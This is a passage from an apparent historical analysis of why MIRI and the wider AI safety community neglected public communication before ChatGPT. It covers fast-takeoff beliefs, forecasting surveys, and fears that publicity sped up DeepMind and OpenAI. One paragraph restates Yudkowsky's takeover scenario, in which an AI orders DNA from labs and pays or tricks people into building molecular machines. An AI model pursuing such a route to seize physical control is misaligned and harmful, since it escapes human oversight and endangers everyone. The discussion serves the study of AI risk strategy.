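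Most importantly, Muehlhauser was counting donors and recruits. He did not ask people who heard a talk whether they now took the danger more seriously or wanted the government to act. Someone who left the Oxford talk worried and wrote to a member of parliament ten years later would not have been counted. This made sense at the time, since MIRI wanted to solve the technical problem itself and, expecting a fast takeoff, saw little use for public opinion. But the review could not show that the public was unable to understand the danger. When many ordinary people heard the argument in 2023, MIRI's staff were surprised by how reasonable the public's responses were.

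MIRI had made its provisional decision in mid-2012 and announced the new strategy in April 2013, so the figures for 2013 cannot have been the reason for it, but they made Muehlhauser more confident in the choice. He planned to cut direct outreach again in 2014, with a few exceptions. One was to publish something about *Transcendence*, the film that Hawking and his co-authors would also use, because it could send a lot of people to MIRI's writings.

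### Keeping research private

In the research part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Muehlhauser wrote that the institute had produced about as much public research on making AI safe that year as in its first twelve years combined, so the strategy seemed to be working. In *Assessing our past and potential impact* (2015), MIRI said it was focusing "solely on novel technical research", although it still had an outreach coordinator, Rob Bensinger, who answered donors' questions and explained the research.

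MIRI took its next large step away from the public in November 2018. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser in 2015, announced in MIRI's *2018 update* (2018) that most research would stay private unless the institute had a particular reason to release it. He thought researchers would work faster if they did not have to explain half-formed ideas to outsiders, and that they could think more freely in private. He also worried that insights into alignment might help others build more powerful AI. He expected the policy to make it harder to attract researchers and donors, and accepted this.

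MIRI could have kept its technical results private and still warned the public, but Soares went further and wrote that the institute was not aiming at any form of "influence, persuasion, or field-building". Anna Salamon, a board member whom he quoted, described MIRI as "sitting reclusively off by itself" and mostly leaving politics and outreach to others. She meant this more or less as praise, because she thought someone had to concentrate on the hardest questions.

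Soares justified the choice partly by claiming that attempts at outreach, influence and field-building already made up a large majority of all research activity motivated by worry about advanced AI. He was using these terms very broadly, and included technical researchers who chose their problems partly to draw colleagues into the field. Few people were speaking to the public, and a great deal of this broader activity could go on without preparing anyone to do so. His argument that other people were already doing outreach was therefore much stronger for outreach to scientists than for outreach to the public.

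He also argued that persuasion works badly until the persuaders have cleared up their own confusion. In the late 1990s, he wrote, even serious thinkers about AI risk said muddled things, and scientists could tell. This is a good reason to do research first, at least when the audience is scientists. But in the same essay he wrote that a 14-year-old could now avoid the old muddles by reading *Superintelligence*. If so, the basic warning was clear enough to give to adults by 2018, even if nobody could yet define alignment precisely.

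### When the research failed

Two years later, the research for which MIRI had given up so much else was not going well. Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) that its main project since 2017, an attempt to find a new and more controllable basis for building AI, had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work, and they were almost as pessimistic about other researchers' approaches.

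The failure of MIRI's main research project removed a large part of the case for staying out of public life. MIRI had moved its people from outreach to research because research seemed the better use of their time. It was also no longer so small that it had to choose between hiring a mathematician and a press officer. It spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, about six times what it had raised in donations in 2014, so a communications specialist on $100,000 a year would have cost less than two per cent of its budget. Yet public communication was not among the three possible plans it listed, which were to house several different lines of research, to commit to a completely new one, or to carry ideas from the old one into later work.

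Over the next two years MIRI's leaders looked for better plans, debated with others in the field and wrote down why they thought the situation was so bad. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and saw no way out through hard work alone. In 2022 he published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. Anyone could read these writings, but he wrote them mostly for people who already knew the arguments. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records a pause in public communications in 2022, but MIRI mentions no pause in its own account of the period and emphasises how much it wrote.

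Before 2023, MIRI's despair about research did not lead it to seek public support for stopping AI development, because it thought a worldwide halt even less likely than a technical solution. A halt was the obvious alternative if no one was going to solve alignment in time, but governments would have needed voters to put up with it. In late 2021, Yudkowsky advised hoping for a miracle that contradicted some part of his picture of the world, and preparing for it without knowing what it would be. A sudden public willingness to listen would have been a good candidate, and preparing for it would have taken fairly little work.

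## Did they expect the public to have time to react?

Many early members of the AI safety community thought the public would learn about dangerous AI too late to do anything. A fast takeoff lasting a week would leave no time for press campaigns, hearings or votes. Others expected slower progress but thought dangerous AI was decades away. Neither group had an urgent reason to train spokespeople, but only the first had a reason never to do so.

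### One clever person in a basement

A commenter on *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment* recalled that in the early 2000s people thought insight mattered far more than resources, so they usually imagined "some bright guy building AI in his basement". Ras1513 had not known this, and conceded that public policy makes little sense as a priority if that is who matters. A government can't regulate such a person as it could a company with a large data centre, because it doesn't know he exists.

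The mathematician I. J. Good proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, a process he called an intelligence explosion. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues explain in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, such machines would then find still more improvements and soon become far smarter than people.

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing. On this view, an AI just below the threshold could look unremarkable, and a small change could set off an intelligence explosion.

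He also described how such an AI might get control of the physical world. It would work out how proteins fold, email DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and pay someone to mix the vials that arrive by courier, or trick them into doing it. The mixture would form a crude molecular machine, which would build better ones. He guessed this would take about a week, and stressed that it was only one path he had happened to think of.

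Computing power was a secondary concern in the chapter. Yudkowsky worried that better hardware would let people build AI with less understanding of what they were doing, but he did not think regulating supercomputers would prevent this, because "yesterday's supercomputer is tomorrow's laptop". He thought the only barrier to dangerous AI was that nobody yet knew how to build it. Fifteen years later, in TIME, he demanded a halt to large training runs. By then the most capable systems needed enormous computing clusters that only a few companies could afford, so governments had something to regulate.

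In October 2013, MIRI's leaders still thought mainly in terms of a small, careful project. That month they discussed their plans with Holden Karnofsky, who later ran Open Philanthropy, and two young researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, the future head of Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he did not expect this to change, so the mission was "just go do it". MIRI did not have to build the AI itself, but he had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its AI safe. He wanted to gather people to do research rather than to influence others.

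How long MIRI kept to this plan is disputed. In comments on *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on the field, Wei Dai, a long-standing member of LessWrong, argued that MIRI was still planning in 2016 to build a self-improving AI with a small team. When the retrospective's author asked for evidence, Wei Dai cited MIRI's statement of the plan from around 2013, the lack of any clear retraction, and a former employee's remarks about recruitment. This is weak evidence that MIRI still held the plan in 2016, but the transcript is enough to show that it did in 2013, when it moved its staff from outreach to research.

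### Everyone, a majority or a few

In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group refuses to go along with it.
- A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the members of the United Nations.
- A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

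He considered unanimous strategies unworkable, including a worldwide halt to a dangerous technology. Majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, he wrote, "if you have decades in which to do your work". Supporters must build a movement from nothing, get it taken seriously and then defeat its opponents, and much depends on luck and on whether the public is already willing to listen. He warned that history books mostly leave out failed movements, and he advised against starting such a campaign without being willing to spend a whole life on it. He thought raising a hundred million dollars for a local project was also hard, but vastly easier than changing global politics.

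For AI, the choice depended on what the first powerful system could do. If it could not cause a catastrophe by itself, and a majority of safe AIs could protect people from a few dangerous ones, public pressure and law could help. For example, legislators could make researchers publish their safety plans, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. Some mistakes would still happen, but humanity would survive them.

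If the first AI to pass some threshold could defeat everybody else, a law that most researchers obeyed would not help. Somebody would have to build a safe one first, and get it right on the first try. Yudkowsky thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely outcome, so he concentrated on this local strategy, although he considered it extremely difficult.

He thought that if AI turned out to improve slowly, it should be possible to switch to a majoritarian strategy, and the harder technical work would not have been wasted. He compared this to a bridge built for trucks, which will also carry cars.

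This is a good argument about engineering but a poor one about politics. By his own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so people who wait to see whether AI develops slowly before they start a movement will have used up much of the time it needs. Elsewhere in the chapter, he wrote that where it was safer to assume slow improvement, he would insist on a plan that did not collapse if AI stayed near human level for years. Public communication seems to be such a case. A cautious planner would prepare for a takeoff that lasts ten years, because communication would be very useful then and useless in a takeoff that lasts a week.

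### The fast takeoff had its critics

Not everyone shared Yudkowsky's view. In 2008 he debated it at length with Robin Hanson, an economist who ran the blog Overcoming Bias, and MIRI later published the exchange as a book. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that spread among competing firms, so that no single project would get far ahead of the rest of the world.

Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, made a different case in his February 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds". He expected AI to transform the economy before anyone built a superintelligent system, because somebody would have built and used slightly worse systems first. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. That would still be extraordinarily fast by historical standards, but everybody would have several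 years to see that something was happening. Yudkowsky and Christiano were still arguing over the essay in September 2021.

By then a good part of the field had moved towards Christiano's view. In the 2023 thread, Ras1513 asked whether people had ignored public persuasion because most of their scenarios involved a fast takeoff. A commenter answered that most people worried about AI had expected a fast takeoff at the start, but that it was less clear whether a majority had "in the last few years". The commenter thought this belief might have played a role but was not the central factor.

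The expectation of a fast takeoff seems to explain much of why MIRI did not prepare, and why the field did not in the years when MIRI was most of it. It can't explain why people who expected a slow takeoff did not prepare either. Their excuse was that AI would change the world a great deal before the real danger came, so a message or policy written in 2018 might be out of date by the time anybody needed it.

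### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky also doubted that a moment of general public alarm would ever come. He explained why in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) recommended. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can match people at all kinds of tasks.

He started from an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Of eight groups of three, five did not react, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 per cent of the time when alone, but only 10 per cent when sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Nobody wanted to look panicky, so each person watched the others staying calm.

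A fire alarm lets people leave a building without feeling foolish, because everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it. It has this effect even though most alarms are false and smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire. Yudkowsky argued that no advance in AI short of AGI itself would ever do the same. He expected plenty of signs that AGI was coming, but thought people would always be able to argue about them.

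Yudkowsky drew some of his reasons from history. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky reasoned that if these men could not foresee their own breakthroughs, outsiders had little chance. He also described a conference panel where famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. He concluded that their confidence was not based on any real model of future progress.

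He also didn't think a clear signal would help much. He expected that institutions that ignored the problem when it was thirty years away would not start thinking clearly when it was five years away. He wrote that if general panic ever came, it would be by coincidence, perhaps after a Hollywood film, and people would focus on relatively trivial dangers.

Later events supported only part of Yudkowsky's argument. He was right that the signs would remain open to dispute, since ChatGPT did not persuade everyone that AGI was near. But hundreds of prominent people signed the extinction statement, which its organisers meant to work much like a fire alarm. A real technical advance, not a film, had prompted this. A warning is still worth planning for even if it convinces only some people.

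The essay is also an odd reason for not preparing, because Yudkowsky wrote it to argue against delay. He urged AI researchers to start on alignment immediately, since there would never be a clear signal that the time had come. His argument applies to press officers too. One reader commented that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so perhaps training mattered more than a clear signal. The reader then doubted whether an alarm was worth setting up, because people should already be working on safety. Still, Ras1513 later found that something quite like a fire drill had been missing.

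### How far away did AI look?

People who rejected fast takeoff usually had long timelines. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had presented work at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked some when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance within 44 years. They asked others a similar-sounding question, when machines could fully take over every occupation, and the combined answer was 121 years.

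Yudkowsky took the gap as proof that the researchers were making up numbers. A commenter suggested, more charitably, that the second group had first estimated when AI could do a series of increasingly difficult jobs, and may have felt obliged to give a later date for "all occupations" than for any of them. Either way, it would have been hard to base a media plan on these figures.

AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, ran it again in the summer of 2022 and got 738 replies. Respondents now gave a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task by 2059, 37 years away. The 2016 survey had given almost the same year, although GPT-3 had come out in between.

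People inside the AI safety community expected advanced AI sooner. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of AI transforming the world within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a median date of about 2050 for such a transformation, and in August 2022 she brought it forward to about 2040. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the predicted date for a fairly weak form of general AI fell from the early 2040s to the late 2020s during the spring of 2022, after a run of new systems from Google and OpenAI.

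All of these dates now look late. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023, the forecast moved from 2059 to 2047. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, now expects such AI within years rather than decades.

The forecasts were also a weak guide to when communications would be needed, because they estimated when AI would match people, and the public started paying attention before then. Someone who correctly expected AGI in 2060 could still have needed a spokesperson in 2023. One commenter in the 2023 thread wrote that until ChatGPT it hadn't been clear that fairly general AI would matter to the public and to regulators "well before full AGI".

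### When does it pay to prepare?

Suppose the public has a 5 per cent chance of suddenly paying attention in any year, and a communications plan goes out of date after two years. (One of the community's defenders in the thread argued that plans would need replacing about that often, as arguments and policy demands changed.) The plan goes unused only if the public doesn't start paying attention in either year, so the chance of using it is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 per cent. If the yearly chance is 30 per cent, the chance of using the plan is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent.

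At 5 per cent a year, then, nine plans out of ten end up in a drawer. Whether that is a waste depends on what a plan costs and how much good it does when someone needs it, compared with improvising. At 5 per cent, it has to be worth about ten times its cost; at 30 per cent, only about twice. The same sum gives the yearly chance at which it makes sense to start:

| Value of a ready plan, as a multiple of its cost | Start once the yearly chance of attention passes |
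|---|---|
| 2 | 29% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 1% |

Nobody knew the yearly chance of public attention, and nobody has measured the value of a communications plan, so the numbers here are only illustrative. A plan might cost $100,000, roughly a year of one specialist's time. If having it ready is worth $200,000, it makes sense to wait until public attention looks fairly likely. If it is worth $5 million, a chance of 1 per cent a year is enough to justify preparing it. People who thought everyone's life was at stake could hardly have valued a better public response at much less than $5 million, unless they doubted that a plan would improve the response.

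Some preparation also stays useful for longer than two years. A person who has learned to give a good television interview may still be good at it ten years later, and Tegmark's reply that people control tigers by being smarter is as relevant as when he first gave it. If preparation stays useful for ten years and the chance of public attention arriving is 5 per cent a year, the probability of using it is 40 per cent. It would have been reasonable to train people and collect answers to objections early, and to leave detailed policy proposals until attention looked closer. But a proposal that takes a year to write would be finished too late if work on it began only when reporters called.

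Someone who expects a fast takeoff, and is therefore 80 per cent sure that public opinion will never have time to matter, should divide the value of a communications plan by five. A plan worth fifty times its cost is then worth ten times its cost, and is still justified once the yearly chance passes 5 per cent. Only near-certainty rules out such inexpensive preparation, and Yudkowsky himself wrote in 2008 that he was unwilling to offer "narrow confidence intervals" on how fast AI would improve.

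### Two or three years' warning

The yearly chance changed over time. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020, two and a half years before ChatGPT. One commenter in the 2023 thread admitted to mostly ignoring this line of work until GPT-3 because they believed real AI would need a different design. GPT-3 could pick up a new pattern from a single example and write passable computer programs, both of which many people had thought impossible or far in the future. The ability to write programs seemed especially important because its absence looked like the main obstacle to an AI improving itself. The same commenter blamed the slow reaction on the pandemic, which left people distracted and disoriented in 2020.

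Another commenter objected that the earlier models were almost unknown outside the field, and that nobody could tell when, if ever, the public would care about them. That is fair, but researchers could have prepared without knowing this. Even if GPT-3 had only raised the yearly chance of public attention from 5 to 10 per cent, the chance of using a plan within two years would have risen from about 10 to 19 per cent.

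At least one person acted on the signs. Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, wrote in the thread that by 2022 he could see a surge of interest coming. He expected language models to pass a certain score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, in 2023, and thought Google would then see AI as a threat to its search engine. At a rich person's party before ChatGPT came out, he had also seen well-connected guests becoming much more anxious about AI. He cut back his technical research and turned to outreach. He finished a paper explaining one of the risks to a lay audience, then held it back for months so that it would appear after GPT-4.

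The center's contest for short arguments about AI risk, held in mid-2022, shows that Hendrycks did change direction, although he told this story afterwards, when it made him look good. Even so, he allowed himself about a year. Work on his overview of catastrophic risks began only that winter, and he was still restructuring it in April 2023, after the pause letter had come out.

One researcher, almost certainly Rohin Shah, probably had a more common experience. He had expected for at least a couple of years that alignment would go mainstream and that the quality of the debate would then fall. He saw no good way to improve public discussion himself, because he was not as gifted a persuasive writer as Yudkowsky. He planned instead to talk in detail with individuals and small groups and to advise people making important decisions, which was a major reason he went to work at an AI company. He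 thought this had gone well, but he was surprised by how suddenly alignment went mainstream. He had assumed that the community would ask for more as it gradually convinced more people. If he had concretely expected a sudden change, he would have wanted some "huge asks" ready in advance.

Another commenter remembered no discussion of the Overton window shifting so abruptly, and had assumed there would be plenty of time to prepare once it began to move. So people who had argued for years about whether AI would leap ahead overnight mostly assumed that public opinion would change gradually. A third commenter relayed a complaint from a friend with a strong forecasting record that rationalists "don't actually do scenario analysis".

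## Did they fear that publicity would speed AI up?

Some people in the AI safety community thought that warning the public about AI could speed up its development. Explaining why AI might kill everyone requires explaining that it might outthink every scientist, general and investor. The listener therefore hears two claims, that such a machine would be enormously powerful and that its makers would probably lose control of it. The first is much easier to believe, and someone who accepts only that one has reason to see AI as the most valuable product anyone could make. Someone who accepts both may decide that a careful person should build it, since somebody is bound to, and may volunteer. Only a listener who also thinks that people can stop or delay the technology has a clear reason to want less of it.

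### Who said so before 2023

Versions of this worry were in print well before ChatGPT. In a 2011 paper on information hazards, Bostrom described an "attention hazard", in which people who keep discussing a dangerous idea show an adversary where to look, even if the idea is already public. He was thinking mainly of weapons, where this was known to have happened. In a 1999 memo, Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

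Two years later Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong and Carl Shulman published a simple model of an AI race. Each team has a level of ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so a team's score is its ability minus its care. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI causes a disaster with a probability of 1 minus its care. For example, a team with an ability of 0.5 that takes full care scores −0.5. A rival with an ability of 0.3 can win by cutting its care to 0.6, which raises its score to −0.3, but its AI then has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster. In this model, extra teams and more hostility between them can both raise the danger. A warning that inspires somebody to start another team may therefore do harm, even if the founder means well.

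Karnofsky came closer to the question of publicity in 2021, when he contrasted a "caution" frame, in which everyone might lose if AI goes badly, with a "competition" frame, in which the right people have to get there first. He feared that most people would come to prefer the competition frame, because they get more excited about good guys beating bad guys than about avoiding an impersonal accident.

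The following August, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that this had already happened. In "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", published on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the leading AI companies "got started by AI safety proponents, for AI safety related reasons".

People did worry at the time that publicity would speed AI up, but it is harder to tell how many kept quiet because of it. Bostrom went on to write *Superintelligence*, and Karnofsky made his remarks in a series of public essays about how important AI was. But anyone who stayed silent for fear of drawing attention to AI would have had little reason to say so publicly.

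### DeepMind's first investor

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines and took their danger seriously. Few investors at the time would have taken either AGI or its danger seriously, so the founders looked for money in America.

According to a *Book Review* of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes a nervous Hassabis, then 34, giving a talk on ways to build AGI at a San Francisco conference that August. Thiel, who had helped found the Summit, invested about £1.4 million in DeepMind.

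The introduction and the investment are well documented, but the inference that DeepMind would not have existed without them is shaky. Hassabis and Legg already had the plan when they met Yudkowsky, so he gave them access to money rather than the idea. They might have found the money elsewhere, though perhaps not in 2010. Another *Book review* of the same biography reports that Thiel invested partly because the company was so contrarian, and that by late 2012 he thought it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more in. If AGI could seem mainstream to Thiel within about two years, DeepMind might have started only a year or two later without Yudkowsky's help.

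Elon Musk's investment in DeepMind fits the argument even better. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes a lunch at his rocket company, SpaceX, where Musk told Hassabis about his plan to settle Mars. Hassabis was selling shares in DeepMind, which hoped to build superintelligent machines. He replied that the plan would work as long as such machines did not follow people to Mars and destroy them. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested in DeepMind to stay close to the technology.

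### OpenAI and the fear of Google

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. In February 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He recommended *Superintelligence*. In a second post he asked governments to regulate the technology, but by late May he wanted to build it.

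Altman's email to Musk of 25 May, the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, said he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. He thought he could get many of the top fifty or so researchers, pay them as a start-up would, and have a non-profit hold the technology for the world. Musk replied that evening that it was probably worth a conversation. A month later Altman described a laboratory that would create the first general AI and treat safety as a "first-class requirement". They announced OpenAI in December.

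Musk's main worry was DeepMind. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes him as saying that it would be really bad news if the company won, "with their one mind to rule the world philosophy". The two cases are connected, because Yudkowsky's introduction helped DeepMind get started, and fear of DeepMind helped persuade Musk to fund a competitor, OpenAI. Some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to found Anthropic, which had raised $580 million by 2022. Alexander wrote that most of this money came from rationalists and effective altruists.

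Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the retrospective *What just happened?*, calls Altman's reasoning "jumping down the slippery slope" in a passage quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. He means that a person sees an outcome as so inevitable that helping it along hardly matters, and ends up as one of the main people pushing for it. A less charitable reading is that Altman wanted to start an exciting company and found a respectable reason to do it.

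The emails can't settle this. They show what Altman told Musk while trying to recruit him. Musk was rich and feared both AI and Google, so Altman had every reason to mention both. Altman had clearly absorbed the argument about AI risk. A commenter on *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman* notes that he and Musk had both read *Superintelligence* and had each met Bostrom at least once in 2015.

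### Altman's compliment

On 3 February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding when AGI was far outside the Overton window, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman thought it safest for AI to arrive soon and improve gradually, so he added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for speeding it up.

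Altman knew first-hand why he had started OpenAI, so his word carries some weight there, but he has less authority on DeepMind. He was also teasing Yudkowsky, one of OpenAI's best-known critics, and "more than anyone else" is surely too strong. A neural network had beaten all its rivals in an image recognition contest in 2012, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were soon competing for the few people who knew how to build such systems. Those companies would have seen that AI was worth money without Yudkowsky, although they might have taken longer to aim at AGI.

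Yudkowsky instead blamed Musk for launching OpenAI. In 2021 he wrote that the launch had badly damaged humanity's chances of survival, because until then the people closest to AGI had been starting to cooperate. Opinion in the field is still divided. A commenter on *I would have solved alignment but I was worried that would* writes that lots of people are very confident the world would be better off if the big laboratories, especially OpenAI, had never existed. Others reply that somebody would have led the race anyway, and that a hedge fund or an indifferent technology giant would have been worse.

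### The wrong audience

Even if outreach caused all of this, it was almost entirely outreach to elites. Thiel met DeepMind's founders through a personal introduction, Musk heard the warning over lunch, and Altman read a difficult book from a university press. To speed up AI, a listener needs money, technical skill or the ability to recruit people who have them. Most television viewers have none of these, although they can vote. The acceleration argument is therefore much stronger against the private conversations that the community kept having than against the mass outreach that it mostly avoided.

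The two audiences overlapped. Anyone could buy a ticket to the Summit or read Yudkowsky's posts, and some of the people Altman described as newly interested in AGI presumably became interested that way. A television documentary might also reach an investor who would never go to such a conference. But potential founders would have made up a much smaller share of the audience for a message aimed at millions than of the audience at a Silicon Valley conference on future technology.

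There was also less to keep secret as time went on. In 2009, someone could reasonably hope that keeping quiet would delay rich people's interest in AGI. After Google bought DeepMind, reportedly for about £400 million, no large technology company needed an activist to tell it that AGI might be valuable. By 2016, staying quiet mainly kept the warning from people who had not yet heard that AGI might be either valuable or dangerous.

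Much of the acceleration that people in the field now regret came from research, not publicity. *What just happened?* traces ChatGPT back to projects that OpenAI's researchers had justified partly as safety work. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. This made models far more pleasant to use. People preferred the answers of one small model trained this way to those of a version of GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. Another project, WebGPT, gave a model internet access to try to make it more honest, and a researcher from that period described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Paul Christiano, who helped develop the feedback method, thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Even if the work did speed AI up, researchers could have done all of it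 without any public outreach.

### Keeping AI researchers friendly

The second fear was that loud warnings would turn AI researchers against the whole subject. In March 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu and known for teaching a popular online machine learning course, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Russell later compared developing AI to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe or drink on arrival.

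Ng mocked the idea, but some of his colleagues felt attacked. A speaker in the podcast episode *The Scouts* recalls that around the time of the Puerto Rico conference, researchers either ignored the worriers or "felt very threatened" by them and feared for their funding. The two groups seldom talked, and each thought the other crazy or unscrupulous. The divide mattered because safety work required people who understood machine learning, and any method it produced would be useless unless the people building AI adopted it.

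Alexander's essay is the fullest statement of this fear from before ChatGPT. He asks the reader to imagine Exxon and Greenpeace going to the same parties as equally beloved parts of a "fossil fuel community", and says AI safety worked this way. The question his readers asked most often was why the movement was not more hostile to AI companies. After considering it, he concluded that the case for turning on them was pretty slim.

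One of Alexander's reasons was that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most harm to those capable of shame, which he thought were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and would hand the lead to companies that cared less. He asked whether people would rather OpenAI reached superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. He admitted that he had made up the dates, but the argument depends heavily on them. Seen from 2022, waiting for Facebook until 2044 would give safety researchers only about a fifth more time. If the dates were instead 2030 and 2060, which Alexander also mentioned as possibilities, researchers would have 38 years instead of eight, and that might well be worth a less careful winner.

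His other reasons concerned goodwill. The companies paid for safety teams that did good work and gave them access to the newest models. Most researchers outside the companies were neutral or mildly positive about safety, but if the movement tried to stop AI research, they might come to see it as a threat to their way of life, as Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Companies on good terms with the movement might also agree to common rules on publishing dangerous results, or slow down in the final stages of AI development, as Hassabis sometimes said he might.

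In reply to the essay, AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* adds that the two sides are also friendly because they want much the same future, a technological utopia with AI as the best tool for building it. An oil company and an environmental group have no such shared goal. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts that December, disputed Alexander's reasons against slowing AI.

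Alexander was arguing against a campaign to obstruct AI companies, which goes much further than warning the public about a danger. Russell gave such warnings for years without losing his standing among computer scientists. Still, the fear seems to have discouraged milder criticism too. Ngo recalls very few public discussions before ChatGPT of whether the community should criticise AI companies at all. He recently looked back at one such post, by Adam Shimi, and was horrified to find that he had voted strongly against it. He thinks he did so because he was scared of "alienating OpenAI", where he started work in 2021. This is one person's memory of one vote, but it is more credible because it reflects badly on him.

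Relations with AI researchers did improve while the AI safety community was being polite. In the AI Impacts surveys, the share of researchers who wanted society to prioritise AI safety research more rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 69 per cent in 2022. Courtesy may have helped, but researchers also saw AI become much more capable in those years.

### Governments that are only half convinced

Since 2023 the worry has shifted from founders speeding AI up to governments doing so. A minister who learns that AI could decide wars, but doesn't learn that nobody yet knows how to control it, may fund a national project to build it before China does. Some people in the field therefore think partial alarm is more dangerous than either indifference or full understanding. If governments are barely interested in AGI, ordinary complaints about jobs, deepfakes and children's safety might slow the companies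 down, much as public unease kept genetically modified crops out of most of Europe. If governments understand the full danger, they might agree to stop.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, illustrated the problem in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He acknowledged that people might lose control of superintelligent AI, but still urged the United States to build it quickly to stay ahead of China. An older precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. Both superpowers knew what the bomb could do, but neither trusted the other enough to agree, and an arms race followed. Ngo now lists the effort to make the American government take AGI much more seriously among the strategies likely to repeat the community's earlier mistakes.

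In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, two Cambridge researchers, warned that merely talking about an AI race might help to start one. But partial alarm does not always encourage a race. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, partly because ministers had heard about the risk of extinction, and its job was to test AI models rather than build them.

If listeners tend to remember AI's power and forget its danger, how a speaker presents the two together matters a great deal, and people can test this in advance on a few hundred strangers. Anyone who took the acceleration argument seriously had a strong reason to finish FHI's abandoned project on robust communication.

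## Did they distrust mass persuasion itself?

Besides worrying that a warning could speed up AI, many people in the AI safety community thought mass persuasion itself was a bad way to spread complicated ideas, and perhaps a slightly dishonest one. Someone replying to Ras1513 recalled that people at MIRI, LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality had "actively resisted" a marketing push to the wider public. Another commenter called every newcomer to the field a liability, and described a nightmare in which a tenth of Americans, some 30 million people, suddenly decided that AI mattered more than anything else. More than 30,000 of them, the commenter thought, would probably be too unpredictable.

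Both comments date from July 2023, but the reasoning behind them had been in print for years, much of it from people writing about subjects other than AI.

### What newspapers did to "earning to give"

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs effective altruism conferences and supports local groups, once made the mass media a main focus. Early effective altruists took ideas to journalists, including "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the salary. The full argument is fairly subtle and depends, for instance, on who would otherwise take the job and whether that person would donate any of the pay. The philosopher William MacAskill took 15 pages of an academic journal to defend it, while newspapers summed it up in headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

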